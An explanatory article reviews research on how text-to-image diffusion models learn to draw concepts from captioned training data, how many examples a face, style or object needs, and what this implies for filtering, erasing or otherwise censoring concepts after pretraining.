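# Whether an image model can follow prompts about a concept it met only in pretraining, and what that means for censoring it afterwards

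## How a diffusion model learns to follow a prompt

A text-to-image diffusion model is a system of neural networks that turns a written request, the prompt, into a picture. It starts from random noise and removes some of the noise at each step until an image remains. Most of its abilities come from pretraining, a very large first training run on general images paired with captions. Those images show animals, landmarks, celebrities and painting styles, as well as nudity and gore unless the developer removes them first. A developer who doesn't want the finished model to draw some of these things has to know whether a model that saw a concept in pretraining needs special training before it can respond to prompts about it.

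Because of how diffusion models are trained, they usually don't need a separate training stage to learn to follow prompts about a concept. A model learns to respond to "bicycle" in the same run, and by the same procedure, in which it learns to draw, provided that enough of the images show bicycles and enough of the captions mention them. How many are enough has to be measured.

A concept is anything a prompt can name and an image can show, such as an object, a person, a style, an act or a kind of scene. Its coverage is how often, and in how many combinations, it appears in training images whose captions name it. A model follows a prompt when an ordinary request for a concept produces images that recognisably show it.

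"Understanding" is a looser word, but in this field it mostly means the same thing. *LLM-grounded Diffusion* (Lian, Li and colleagues, 2023) used "prompt understanding" for the ability to produce images that match the request. It reported that Stable Diffusion and its successor SDXL, two widely used models of the time, often failed at this when a prompt involved negation, counting, spatial relations or the pairing of attributes with objects. This meaning covers only the model's behaviour. A model may draw a recognisable bicycle without representing anything about what pedals do, and pictures alone cannot show whether it has some richer comprehension. That question doesn't matter for censorship, because the developer wants to prevent the picture.

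### One training step

A text encoder turns a caption or prompt into a list of vectors, one for each token (a word or piece of a word). A denoiser then uses those vectors to estimate the noise in a noisy image. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) set out the basic procedure without text. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) added captions and moved the process from pixels to a compressed version of the image, with a separate network that compresses and decompresses it. One training step then runs as follows.

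1. Take an image x₀ and its caption from the training set, say a photograph with the caption "a red bicycle against a brick wall".
2. Pick a noise level t at random, sample random noise ε of the same size as the image, and mix the two: xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε. When aₜ is close to 1 the image is almost intact, and when it is close to 0 almost nothing but noise remains. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 levels.
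3. Run the caption through the text encoder to get its vectors, c.
4. Give xₜ, t and c to the denoiser, which returns an estimate of the noise, ε̂(xₜ, t, c).
5. Compute the squared difference between the estimate and the true noise, and adjust the weights slightly to make it smaller.

Over many images, captions and noise levels, training lowers the average of that squared error:

L = E ‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, t, c)‖²

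The model learns to connect words with shapes because captions improve its estimates. This formula doesn't mention bicycles, and training uses no list of concepts and no labels for which pixels go with which word. At a high noise level, the bicycle is invisible in xₜ, and the best estimate under squared error is an average over all the images that might be underneath. Without the caption, that average is a blur of the whole training set; the caption narrows it to a blur of bicycles against walls, which is closer to the true image. A denoiser that ignores captions therefore has a higher loss than one that uses them, so the adjustments in step 5 push the model towards using them.

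Kong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Diffusion via Information Decomposition*, made this exact. For an ideal denoiser,

log p(x | c) − log p(x) = ½ ∫ E[ ‖ε − ε̂(x_α)‖² − ‖ε − ε̂(x_α, c)‖² ] dα

where α is the noise level, measured as the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio. On the left is how much more probable the caption makes the image. On the right is the drop in denoising error once the denoiser has the caption, summed over all noise levels. Averaged over image-caption pairs, both sides equal the mutual information between captions and images. So whatever information captions carry about pictures is available as a reduction in loss, down to the last word. A word that regularly accompanies some visual pattern carries such information whether the pattern is a bicycle, a painter's brushwork or a wound. Real denoisers only approximate the ideal one, though, and a word found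 in a handful of captions adds so little to the average loss that training may barely register it.

Many newer models use a variant called flow matching, in which the noisy image is the straight-line mix (1 − t) · x₀ + t · ε and the network estimates the difference ε − x₀. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal et al., 2024), the Stable Diffusion 3 paper, showed that this loss is a reweighted form of the noise-estimation loss, so the same argument applies.

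Esser and colleagues also tested the effect of captions alone. They trained two models of the same size for 250,000 steps, one on the original captions and one on a mix in which a vision-language model had rewritten half of the captions in more detail. On GenEval, a test that checks images for the requested objects, counts, colours and positions, the rewritten captions raised the overall success rate from 43.3% to 49.8%. Correct placement rose from 6.5% to 18.0%, and correct pairing of colours with objects from 11.8% to 24.8%. Scores for single objects and simple colours fell by one to three points. Only the captions differed, so how well training data covers a concept depends on how the captions describe it as well as on whether the images show it. The researchers kept half of the original captions because a captioning model leaves out concepts it does not know, and the image model might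 then lose them too.

### How the words reach the picture

Inside the denoiser of Rombach and colleagues, text acts on the image through cross-attention. Each patch of the image produces a query vector, and each text token produces a key and a value. The patch receives a weighted average of the values:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

Here d is the dimension of the query and key vectors, and the softmax turns each patch's scores into positive weights that sum to one.

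Suppose the prompt contains "bear" and "bird" and the vectors have only two entries. "Bear" has the key (2, 0) and the value (1, 0), and "bird" has the key (0, 2) and the value (0, 1). A patch with the query (2, 0) scores 4 against "bear" and 0 against "bird". Dividing by √2 gives 2.83 and 0, and the softmax turns these into weights of 0.94 and 0.06. The patch therefore receives (0.94, 0.06), which is nearly all "bear". A patch with the query (0, 2) gets the reverse, and one with the query (1, 1), perhaps on the boundary between the animals, gets half of each. In a real model the vectors are much longer, many such computations run side by side, and training sets all the numbers. If giving more weight to "bear" improves a patch's noise estimate, training moves the patch's query and the key for "bear" closer together.

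Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022), in *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control*, plotted these weights in Imagen, a Google model, and found the same pattern as in the toy example, with the weights for the bear's pixels concentrated on the word "bear". They also generated an image of a lemon cake, saved its attention weights and reused them with a prompt for another kind of cake. The layout stayed the same, whereas reusing only the random seed gave a quite different composition. The weights therefore help determine where things appear in the image, although Kong and colleagues caution that attention to a word does not guarantee that the word affects the final image.

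Most systems then strengthen the prompt's effect. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, replaced the conditioning label with an empty token at random during training, so that one network learned to denoise both with and without it. In a text-to-image model the caption takes the label's place. At each step of generation the system computes both estimates and combines them:

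ε̃ = (1 + w) · ε̂(xₜ, c) − w · ε̂(xₜ)

If one entry of the estimate is 0.2 without the prompt and 0.5 with it, then w = 2 gives 3 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.2 = 1.1. The prompt alone raises the entry by 0.3, and guidance increases that to 0.9. A higher w makes the images match the prompt more closely but vary less. It cannot add knowledge the model lacks, because if a word doesn't change the denoiser's estimate, the gap between the two estimates is zero and no value of w will make the concept appear. Kong and colleagues give two measures of how much information a caption gives the model about an image, and the second is the size of this gap, squared and summed over noise levels.

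Newer models have largely replaced the one-way arrangement, in which image patches take in information from the text but the text vectors don't change. Esser and colleagues put text and image tokens into a single sequence. The two kinds of token have separate weights but share one attention operation, so every token can use information from every other. Trained on the same data, this design did better than a cross-attention version on validation loss, image quality and agreement with the caption. *TIDE* (2026) describes it as the architecture of most leading models. FLUX.1, a widely studied open model, has 19 blocks of this type followed by 38 in which text and image also share weights. *Z-Erase* (2026) deals with models that share weights from the first block.

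Information does flow both ways between the text and image tokens. *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026) describes classifiers that use only the text tokens inside FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 to predict whether a requested object is missing from the picture. They are most accurate midway through generation. The text encoder has no access to the picture, so this information must have come from the image tokens.

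The prompt influences the image mostly in the early steps of generation. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, broke the computations of a four-step version of FLUX.1 into interpretable features, internal signals that activate for things like cats or the colour red, and traced which features influenced which. Across 20 image features, the share of influence that came from the text fell from 89.9% at the first step to 5.4% at the last. Suppressing the text features for "cat" removed the cat from 72.2% of images when done in the first two steps, and from none when done in the last two. The shift was slower in Stable Diffusion 3.5, so the timing varies between models, but an attempt to steer a model away from a concept during generation probably has to come early.

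### Two sources of knowledge

Developers usually use a pretrained text encoder and freeze its weights while the denoiser trains. Stable Diffusion used CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. FLUX.1 gets its text tokens from T5, a language model. Newer systems use larger models that handle both text and images. *LongCat-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes a system built on Qwen2.5-VL, and *SeFi-Image* (2026) describes one built on the language part of Qwen3-VL.

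The encoder contributes relations between words that it learned in its own earlier training, for instance that a panther is a kind of cat, or that a bat next to a glove is sports equipment. As *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) points out, the encoder's output depends only on the prompt, not on the image in progress. The denoiser has to supply the knowledge of what a panther looks like in a form that can produce pixels.

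Kong and colleagues offer some evidence of how much the denoiser contributes. They had Stable Diffusion 2.1 and OpenCLIP, which supplies Stable Diffusion's text encoder, pick an image's true caption from versions with the words rearranged. Stable Diffusion scored 69.1% on captions about relations between objects and 72.0% on captions about attributes, compared with 51.4% and 64.6% for OpenCLIP. Because the encoder was frozen, they credit the gain to the denoiser and its training. Stable Diffusion did better than OpenCLIP on "sitting on" (78.9% against 49.7%) but worse on "beneath" (50% against 90%). They suspect that much of the improvement comes from easy cases, such as a boy sitting on a chair, where the reversed caption would be absurd.

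The division between the text encoder and the denoiser is not complete, because CLIP was trained on images as well as text, and joint-attention models keep updating the text vectors inside the denoiser. Still, training an encoder on millions of sentences containing a word doesn't give the denoiser any images of the thing, and the denoiser can respond only to distinctions that the encoder passes on, however many images it was trained on. Researchers can swap one encoder for another to test whether an ability depends on the encoder or the denoiser.

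### Where in the network a concept sits

In *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025) investigated which parts of the denoiser carry which concepts. They wrote prompts for the styles of 1,108 artists and for 171 other targets: copyrighted characters, sensitive content, celebrities, landmarks and animals. For each block of the network, they measured how much the concept's tokens contributed to the image tokens through attention, averaged the result over patches, prompts and random seeds, and ranked the blocks. To check the ranking, they generated the images again with a neutral prompt in the top-ranked blocks and the full prompt everywhere else. For example, the top-ranked blocks would get "a character walking through a desert" while the rest got "the Batman walking through a desert". If the new image no longer showed Batman, those blocks were the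 ones that had introduced him into the original.

How widely knowledge was spread across blocks depended on the model and the concept. It was concentrated in a small group of SANA's 10 blocks and more spread out across PixArt-α's 28. In FLUX.1, which has 57 blocks, the intervention removed copyrighted characters, places and celebrities much more easily than animals, and changing just two blocks visibly affected copyrighted characters. In PixArt-α, four blocks were enough for the styles of about 80% of the artists, but Picasso's style typically took six to eight and Van Gogh's around twelve. Styles with more detail and texture seemed to need more blocks, but that pattern rests on a language model's description of the artists.

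Zarei and colleagues then used the map to remove styles, retraining only 5 of PixArt-α's 28 blocks. This suppressed the target styles about as well as retraining all 28 blocks, harmed neighbouring concepts less, and used roughly 30% less memory.

The check withholds a word from certain blocks without changing their weights, so it shows where the word "Batman" influences the image. The visual patterns that make up Batman could partly lie elsewhere in the model. The authors also note that no ground truth exists to test such a map against, and that their method cannot determine how many blocks a concept needs without looking at the resulting images.

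Mazur and colleagues found that a model's depiction of a concept also depends on features for associated concepts. On prompts for a baseball bat, they suppressed features that fire on related words such as "batter" and "glove" but left the features for the bat itself intact. In 87.5% of images, the object kept its shape but became a plain wooden stick. Associations can also override the prompt. Asked for a white stop sign, a black ladybug or a blue pomegranate, the unmodified model produced the requested colour only 16.7% of the time, because features tied to the objects' names pushed the colour towards red. Anyone removing a concept from such a network has to deal with these associations, even where a few blocks dominate.

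### Shown, shown in parts, or absent

Whether a pretrained model can respond to a prompt about a concept depends on its training images and their captions. If the images showed the concept and the captions named it, the model has learned to connect the word with the concept's appearance, and an ordinary prompt will usually produce it. Most disputes about censoring a finished model concern concepts of this sort. If the images showed the concept but the captions didn't name it, the denoiser can still learn the visual pattern, but the word for it will have little effect on the output.

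When the training images showed a concept's parts but never together, the model has to compose the concept by combining those parts. Models do this with mixed success. Kang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Rare Text Semantics Were Always There in Your Diffusion Transformer*, observed that a model that could draw a child riding a swing struggled to draw a carrot riding one. When they spread the text vectors further apart inside the denoiser, without retraining the model, rare combinations came out more clearly. So at least some of these failures happen because the model doesn't use knowledge it already has.

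The training data may also lack both a concept and anything the model could combine to draw it. The denoiser still receives the concept's name as a vector, which may be close to the vectors of related words, so the model may draw a related concept it already knows. To draw the concept itself, the model needs new images, usually through fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of images.

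A developer who wants to keep a concept out of the output can act at several points:

- Before pretraining, data filtering removes images of the concept from the training set. Esser and colleagues filtered out sexually explicit images in this way before they trained Stable Diffusion 3 at scale.
- After pretraining, concept erasure changes the model's weights so that it stops drawing a named concept. Whatever it can still draw of that concept afterwards is residual knowledge.
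- When a request arrives, a prompt filter can refuse or rewrite it.
- During generation, steering alters the text vectors or the attention inside the denoiser. *Unified Safe In-context Image Generation in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026), for example, restricts the flow of unsafe information between tokens.
- Once the picture exists, an image filter can block it. Researchers use similar classifiers to compute an unsafe rate, the share of a model's images that the classifier flags.

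All of these except data filtering are post-hoc censorship, meaning any restriction that a developer adds after pretraining. Prompt filters, image filters and steering leave the learned links between words and pictures in the weights, and only erasure tries to change those links. The difference matters most for models with open weights, because anyone can download and change these models and run them without the filters or steering.

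## How many captioned examples a concept needs

A few hundred captioned images can be enough for a pretrained model to draw a recognisable face or painting style. Drawing ordinary objects correctly almost every time seems to take tens of thousands. Most of the evidence comes from Stable Diffusion 1 and 2, which are old models. Researchers still study them because their training images came from LAION, a collection of web images and captions that anyone could search. The exact numbers may not carry over to current models, but the experiments show how ability grows with the number of captioned examples, and why an ordinary prompt can fail to produce something the model has learned.

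### A similar gain for every tenfold increase

*No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) compares how often 4,029 concepts appear in training data with how well models handle them. The concepts come from 27 test datasets covering animals, vehicles, food, activities, scenes and other subjects. The researchers searched for them in five training datasets, the largest with about 400 million image-caption pairs, and tested 10 versions of CLIP, which matches images with text, and 24 image generators.

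They counted a concept in three steps.

1. They indexed the captions by the words in them, reduced to their base forms. For a concept of several words, they kept the captions that contained all of them.
2. They ran an image-tagging model over the pictures, with a short description of each concept to help it, and accepted a tag only if the model gave it a probability of at least 0.7.
3. They kept the pairs that appeared on both lists.

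A photograph of a bicycle captioned "my new ride" therefore doesn't count towards "bicycle", and neither does a picture of an empty road with a caption about bicycles.

Performance rose by roughly the same amount each time the count grew tenfold. To see what this means, take some invented numbers and suppose that a model's score on a concept with n matching pairs is

score = 20 + 10 · log₁₀(n)

A concept with 100 pairs scores 40, one with 1,000 scores 50, one with 10,000 scores 60 and one with 100,000 scores 70. Going from 40 to 50 takes 900 more pairs, while going from 60 to 70 takes 90,000. The researchers describe this pattern when they write that models need exponentially more data for linear improvements.

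The measured curves are less regular. For one CLIP model trained on 12 million pairs, average accuracy was 21.5% on concepts with 1 to 10 matching pairs, 27.8% with 10 to 100, 39.5% with 100 to 1,000, and 50.4% with 1,000 to 10,000. For a model trained on the dataset of 400 million pairs, accuracy rose from 46.4% to 65.0% over the same range, but concepts with no counted pairs scored 47.4%. One likely reason is that the count missed some matching pairs, because the researchers set a strict threshold for tags to avoid false matches and accepted that it would exclude some true ones. A developer who searches a dataset for a concept and finds nothing can't be sure that the model never saw it.

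Udandarao and colleagues ran two controls to test whether something other than frequency explained the trend. A model might do well on a common concept just because its training data contain near-copies of the test images. They first repeated the analysis on a model trained on a set of 200 million images after removing the 50 million most similar to the test images. Accuracy fell sharply, but the trend remained. It also remained for a model trained on 30 million synthetic image-caption pairs with a deliberately different mix of concepts. Both controls used CLIP models, so they don't directly show that the trend is equally robust for image generators.

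The evidence on generators is weaker in other ways too. The main text of the paper reports aesthetic scores, which estimate how attractive an image looks, not whether it matches the prompt. Scores for agreement between image and prompt, given in the appendices, also rise with frequency, but the researchers found the trend slightly less pronounced for generators, and existing human ratings gave inconsistent results. The automatic agreement scores come from CLIP, which is worse at recognising rare concepts, so a low score could reflect CLIP's error rather than the generator's.

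To check, the researchers had Stable Diffusion 1.4 draw headshots of 360 people from Wikidata, a public database. Six volunteers compared each headshot with real photographs and judged whether it depicted the person accurately, somewhat or not at all. Accuracy again rose roughly in line with the logarithm of how often the person's name appeared in captions. The study was small and covered only faces, but it measured whether the requested person appeared, which is what matters for following a prompt.

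These experiments compare different concepts within a dataset. None of them removed some of a concept's images and retrained the model. If the trend did hold for removal, filtering out 90% of a concept's 100,000 images would lower its score only from 70 to 60 under the invented formula.

### The rare majority

In the datasets that Udandarao and colleagues searched, more than two-thirds of the concepts had almost negligible counts relative to the size of the dataset. The same concepts tended to be common or rare in all four datasets they compared, even though the datasets differed greatly in size and cleaning. The correlations between the datasets' concept counts ranged from 0.63 to 0.97. A developer who collects a new dataset from the web will probably get a similar distribution. *Imbalance in Balance* (2025) also reports a long tail of rare concepts in the training data it examined.

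The researchers collected 290 of the rarest concepts into a separate test. They prompted three generators to draw the 25 rarest and, for comparison, 25 of the most frequent, then used each picture to search a gallery of real photographs. The top search result showed the right concept less often for rare concepts than for common ones, by 13 percentage points with SDXL and 11 with Stable Diffusion 2. Typical failures included the ocarina (a small wind instrument) and the chuck-will's-widow (a bird).

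More recent models still fail on concepts of this kind. *CuRe* (Rege, Nie and colleagues, 2025) tested generators on 300 foods, buildings, garments and other cultural items from 64 countries. One was banku, a dumpling from Ghana. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, FLUX.1 [dev] and Ideogram 2.0 could not draw it faithfully from only its name and country, and the researchers' examples of failures include a bank and a man. Adding the word "dumpling" helped, but a Ghanaian rater pointed out that the result looked like a generic dumpling. The prompt had steered the model to a related concept that it could draw better. Rege and colleagues attribute such errors to too few training examples.

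Most of these studies deal with one concept at a time. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) adapted the counting method to new combinations of objects, but for CLIP rather than image generators.

### When a face or a style becomes recognisable

*How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?* (Verma, Rassin and colleagues, 2024) defines the imitation threshold as the smallest number of training images of a concept from which a model produces recognisable images of it. A developer who wants to keep a person or an artist's style out of a model's output needs to know this threshold.

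The direct way to find the threshold would be to train many models from scratch, each with a different number of images of the same concept. One study estimated that this would cost about $10 million for a single concept with 100,000 available images, so it compared many concepts in existing models instead. It used four sets of 400 concepts each: celebrities, politicians, classical art styles and modern art styles, treating each artist as a separate style.

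For each concept, the researchers searched LAION's captions for the name, downloaded up to 100,000 of the matching images, and used a face- or style-recognition model to check which ones showed the person or the artist's work. On average, only about 60% did. They then generated 1,000 images per concept, using five prompts with 200 random seeds each, and measured how similar these were to the ten training images that matched them best. They didn't compare them with every training image because that would have penalised a model for drawing an actor at only one age.

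Finally, they sorted the concepts by count and ran a change-detection algorithm on the similarity scores. The algorithm divides a sequence into stretches with different averages, and they took the first boundary as the threshold.

| Model | Celebrities | Politicians | Classical styles | Modern styles |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.5 | 364 | 234 | 112 | 198 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 527 | 369 | 185 | 241 |

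Verma and colleagues summarise the thresholds as 200 to 600 images, although three of those for art styles are lower. Versions 1.1 and 1.5 were trained on a dataset of 2.3 billion image-caption pairs, so 364 images are about one in every six million.

People mostly agreed with the automatic scores. Fifteen participants rated pictures of 40 celebrities, half below the threshold and half above. Their ratings correlated with the similarity scores at 0.85, and the threshold matched their judgement of who was recognisable 82.5% of the time. An art expert who rated 20 styles agreed with the threshold in 95% of cases.

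The estimate depends on three assumptions:

- Concepts of the same type are interchangeable, so a politician with 300 training images shows how well the model would draw any other politician with 300.
- No outside factor influences both a concept's count and its similarity score.
- Every image of a concept contributes equally to learning it.

In support of the first assumption, the researchers found that concepts with nearly equal counts had nearly equal scores on average, with a mean difference below 0.01 in every set. But some of these means are negative, so differences in opposite directions may have cancelled out, and individual concepts could still differ widely.

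The researchers' own evidence casts doubt on the assumption about equal contributions. Cacee Cobb appeared in 706 training images, well above the threshold for celebrities, but the model drew her poorly. She was alone in only six of those images, and the researchers suspect that other people in a picture make it harder for the model to connect a name with a face. Politicians had about twice as many single-person images as celebrities, which may explain their lower threshold.

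Other exceptions turned out to be counting errors. The model drew the actor Thandiwe Newton far better than expected from the 172 images captioned with that name. She appeared in 12,177 more under another spelling, Thandie Newton, and the text encoder gives the two spellings very similar vectors. A developer who removed only the images captioned with the first spelling would have left nearly all of her pictures in the training set.

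Thresholds also vary between models, and they were higher for Stable Diffusion 2.1. The researchers suspect this is because it uses a different text encoder, since versions 1.1 to 1.5 share an encoder and had nearly identical thresholds for politicians. But version 2.1 was also trained on different data, which could also explain the higher thresholds.

### Recognisable is a lower bar than good

A threshold of a few hundred images is compatible with an exponential need for data. In the invented formula above, suppose people start to recognise a concept when its score reaches 45, which takes about 316 images. If a good image requires a score of 75, the model needs about 316,000, because each additional 10 points takes ten times as many images.

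The prompts also made the concept easy to recognize. Verma and colleagues asked for close-ups of a face or paintings in a given style, so the concept filled most of the picture. Placing the same person in an unusual scene also depends on how well the training data covers combinations of concepts.

The threshold of 364 is better read as the rough region where celebrities' faces start to become recognisable than as a sharp cutoff. The trend with frequency suggests a smooth rise, and an algorithm that divides a sequence into levels will place boundaries even on a smooth curve. The researchers recommend erring on the low side where privacy is at stake, because a model that can imitate someone below the threshold does more harm than one that fails to imitate someone above it.

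For censorship, the lower threshold usually matters more, because even a crude picture of a forbidden subject can be bad enough. If a filter removed 99% of the 100,000 images of a person in a dataset, the remaining 1,000 would still exceed every threshold in the table. These experiments didn't test acts or kinds of scene, which may need more or fewer images than faces. Finding out would require training runs that vary the share of unsafe images.

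### Concepts that the model draws badly but has learned

A few hundred captioned images aren't always enough for a model to learn a concept. In *Generating images of rare concepts using pre-trained diffusion models*, Samuel, Ben-Ari and colleagues (2023) had Stable Diffusion 2.1 draw the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs of animals and objects. A separate image classifier judged whether each picture showed the right class. It judged 97.1% of pictures correct for classes with more than a million mentions in LAION's captions, and 94.5% for classes with between 10,000 and a million. Below 10,000 mentions, accuracy fell to 52.2%, although many of these classes had thousands of mentions. For example, the model often failed to draw a pay phone or an oxygen mask.

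These results are compatible with the much lower thresholds for faces and styles. Samuel and colleagues counted mentions in captions without checking the pictures, so the real number of examples was probably smaller. The classifier also had to pick the exact class out of 1,000, some of which look alike. About half of the generated pictures were right, so the model had learned something about many of these classes but couldn't draw them reliably.

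The researchers proposed that whether the model draws a rare concept correctly depends on the starting noise. During training, a common concept such as a dog is paired with so many noise patterns that the model learns to draw a dog from almost any of them. A rare concept is paired with far fewer, so only some starting patterns lead to a correct picture.

To test this, they searched for better starting noise. Their method, SeedSelect, generates a picture from random noise and compares it with real photographs of the concept, typically three to five, using both CLIP's image features and Stable Diffusion's own compressed image format. It then adjusts the noise, but not the model's weights, to bring the picture closer to the photographs, and repeats until the match stops improving. This usually took one to four minutes on a powerful graphics processor.

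With the chosen noise, accuracy on the rare ImageNet classes rose from 52.2% to 76.1%. It rose from 52.0% to 80.9% on bird species with fewer than 10,000 mentions, and from 26.9% to 68.8% on rare classes in iNaturalist, a large collection of plant and animal photographs. Fine-tuning the model on the reference photographs raised accuracy on the rare ImageNet classes to only 61.4%. Human raters who compared the two methods on such classes preferred SeedSelect's picture 69% of the time and the fine-tuned model's 16%.

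The search probably mostly brings out what the model learned in pretraining. Samuel and colleagues report poor pictures of extremely rare concepts, those with just a few examples in LAION. If the photographs supplied all the missing knowledge, it shouldn't matter how often the model had seen the concept in training. The photographs could still supply some of it, because the starting noise consists of thousands of numbers, which the search adjusts to make the result resemble the photographs.

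The method of Kang and colleagues, which spreads the text vectors further apart inside newer models, avoids this objection because it uses no reference images. For example, it keeps "tower" and "water" distinct in a request for an Eiffel Tower made of water. In a test with 500 random seeds, spreading the vectors moved them closer to the meaning of the prompt about 75% of the time. In the other cases the rare element was often still missing, so the researchers added a step that corrects the direction. Their examples are mostly unusual combinations of familiar things, so they are better evidence for the general point than for a model's knowledge of a rare object. *Rare Concept Generation via Counterfactual Inference in Diffusion Models* (2026) likewise argues that pretrained models have an untapped ability to draw rare concepts, and attributes failures to a bias towards common knowledge.

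A failed prompt therefore does not prove that a model has not learned a concept. If a developer types a concept's name and gets a wrong picture, the cause may be an unlucky seed or unhelpful wording. A serious test would use many seeds and several descriptions, and ideally a search guided by real images. A determined user could run the same search on any model with open weights.

### Pictures without names

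Captions matter as much as images, because a concept that is pictured but never named is hard to request. The model may still generate the concept when prompted with another word that often appeared in the captions of those images.

Mismatches between images and captions are common. Udandarao and colleagues counted the pairs whose image and caption had no detected concept in common. These made up 5.3% of the dataset of 400 million pairs, 14.3% of LAION-Aesthetics, which they used to study image generators, and 36.5% of a dataset from the photo-sharing site Flickr. They also checked 200 random pairs by hand in each of four datasets and found similar rates, including 40.5% for the Flickr data. Flickr users often describe the occasion rather than what the photograph shows.

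This measure probably understates the problem for any particular concept. If a picture shows a street, a dog and a bicycle and the caption mentions only the dog, the pair counts as aligned, but it teaches the model little about the word "bicycle".

Verma and colleagues searched 100,000 random LAION images for people the captions didn't name. Their face-recognition model found Abraham Lincoln in 52 images, but only one of the captions mentioned him. For Kate Middleton, one of 34 captions mentioned her. Some of these matches may be mistakes, and the researchers think the misses are too small a fraction of all images to undermine their method. They warn that counting by captions would fail for things too ordinary for people to mention, such as phones, shoes and trees. Many captions still name these things, but a rare concept has fewer, so missing names could leave it with too few for an ordinary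 prompt to work.

Machine-written captions could widen this gap for sensitive content. Many developers now caption their training images with a vision-language model. Such a model could leave out concepts it doesn't know, and it could also leave out things its own developer trained it to avoid, or describe them more mildly.

The evidence for this is indirect. *From Pixels to Prose* (2024), which presents a large dataset of detailed image captions, describes several filters that remove sexual and other unsafe images. The researchers also passed all their data through Google's Gemini service and counted its safeguards as extra protection. *SafeR-CLIP* (2025) describes safety training for vision-language models and tests how far this training suppresses sensitive content in the captions they produce. If a developer used such a model to caption an image generator's training data, the captions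 would lack words that the generator needs.

Neither work measures the effect on an image generator, so the size of the effect is unknown. Even if softened captions make a concept harder to request, the pictures would still be in the training set, and a user might generate the concept by describing it differently.

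## Concepts the model has seen only in parts

An image model trained on many pictures of lizards and many of purple objects may combine the two to draw a purple lizard, even if no training image showed one. So a developer who deletes every image of a forbidden combination may leave the model able to assemble it from its parts.

Image models can't always combine concepts they learned separately. *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (Okawa, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) shows that Stable Diffusion 2.1 could draw lizards and goldfish in unusual colours but struggled with a panda, changing the background or the lighting instead of the animal's colour. Such examples are hard to interpret, because nobody can be sure which combinations are missing from billions of web images. Researchers therefore train small models on images they generate themselves, so they know exactly what the training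 data contains.

### Eight kinds of object

Okawa and colleagues generated 5,000 images of single objects with three properties: shape (circle or triangle), colour (red or blue) and size (large or small). These allow eight combinations. The model received the three values directly, as a short list of numbers, so a text encoder couldn't confuse them.

In the main experiment, the training images showed only four of the eight combinations. These were large red circles and the three kinds of object that differ from them in one property: large red triangles, large blue circles and small red circles. The model therefore saw both shapes, both colours and both sizes. The researchers then asked it for the other four combinations.

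They define the concept distance between two combinations as the number of properties in which they differ:

d(A, B) = the number of properties i for which Aᵢ ≠ Bᵢ

The distance of a new combination from the training data is the number of properties in which it differs from the closest combination in those data. A small red triangle is at distance 1, because it differs from a small red circle only in shape. A small blue triangle is at distance 2, because every combination in the training data differs from it in at least two properties. The measure is crude, since it treats a change of colour and a change of shape as equally large, and it serves only as a baseline.

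The model learned the new combinations in order of distance. By its fourth pass through the training images (epoch 4), it drew roughly the right shapes and sizes, but it made nearly everything red, the most common colour in its data, until about epoch 10. It began to draw blue objects at distance 1 around epoch 20, and quite suddenly began to draw small blue triangles around epoch 40.

Okawa and colleagues found the same order when they added background colour as a fourth property. They found it only partly in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, where the properties were gender, smiling and hair colour. In that test, the model learned one of the new combinations before the ones in its training data, which they attribute to the photographs showing more women than men.

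### Why the ability seems to appear suddenly

A picture of a small blue triangle is right only if its size, colour and shape are all right. The researchers trained a classifier for each property and multiplied the probabilities that the three classifiers gave to the requested values:

accuracy = P(shape) × P(colour) × P(size)

If all three probabilities are 0.5, the accuracy is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, and if all three are 0.9, it is about 0.73. Accuracy rises most when the probabilities are already high. Raising each from 0.9 to 1 adds 0.27, which is more than raising each from 0 to 0.6 adds.

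One slowly learned skill can also keep overall accuracy low. In this experiment, the model could produce the right shape and size well before it could produce the right colour. If the probabilities of getting shape and size right are both 0.95, accuracy is 0.09 when the probability for colour is 0.1, and 0.81 when it is 0.9. Someone who looked only at the final score would think the model had gone from almost no ability to high ability, when it had only learned the last of three skills.

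Okawa and colleagues suggest that this multiplication partly explains why large models seem to gain abilities abruptly as they grow. They illustrate the idea with a simple formula. Suppose a picture requires n separate abilities, the model has a probability p of acquiring each one at any training step, and it never loses an ability. After t steps, the probability that it has all n is

P = (1 − (1 − p)ᵗ)ⁿ

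If the model has a 1% chance of acquiring each ability at each step (p = 0.01), it needs 230 steps to have a 90% chance of acquiring one ability, 335 steps for all three in a set of three, and 454 for all ten in a set of ten. A scene that needs ten times as many abilities therefore takes only about twice as long. If real training resembled this formula, having many parts wouldn't be enough to keep a model from learning to produce a forbidden scene. But the formula assumes that abilities are independent and never lost, and neither is true of real models.

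### Rare parts, and parts that always come together

The researchers also varied how many images of one combination the training data contained, from 0 to 300. The model learned to change an object's colour after about 10 images of large blue circles. It needed many more images of large red triangles to learn to change the shape, and the ability appeared only once their number passed a threshold. In both cases, the model needed more images to draw new combinations than to draw the ones in its data.

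Okawa and colleagues are hopeful about data filtering. A filter will always miss some images in a large dataset, but the model may still fail to learn the concept if the number left is below the threshold. This fits Verma and colleagues' finding that recognisable faces and styles required a few hundred images. But the threshold is hard to know in advance, since colour and shape needed very different numbers of images even in a dataset with only three properties.

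A model also needs to see the parts separately. In another experiment, a model prompted for small circles drew small triangles because every small object in its training data was a triangle.

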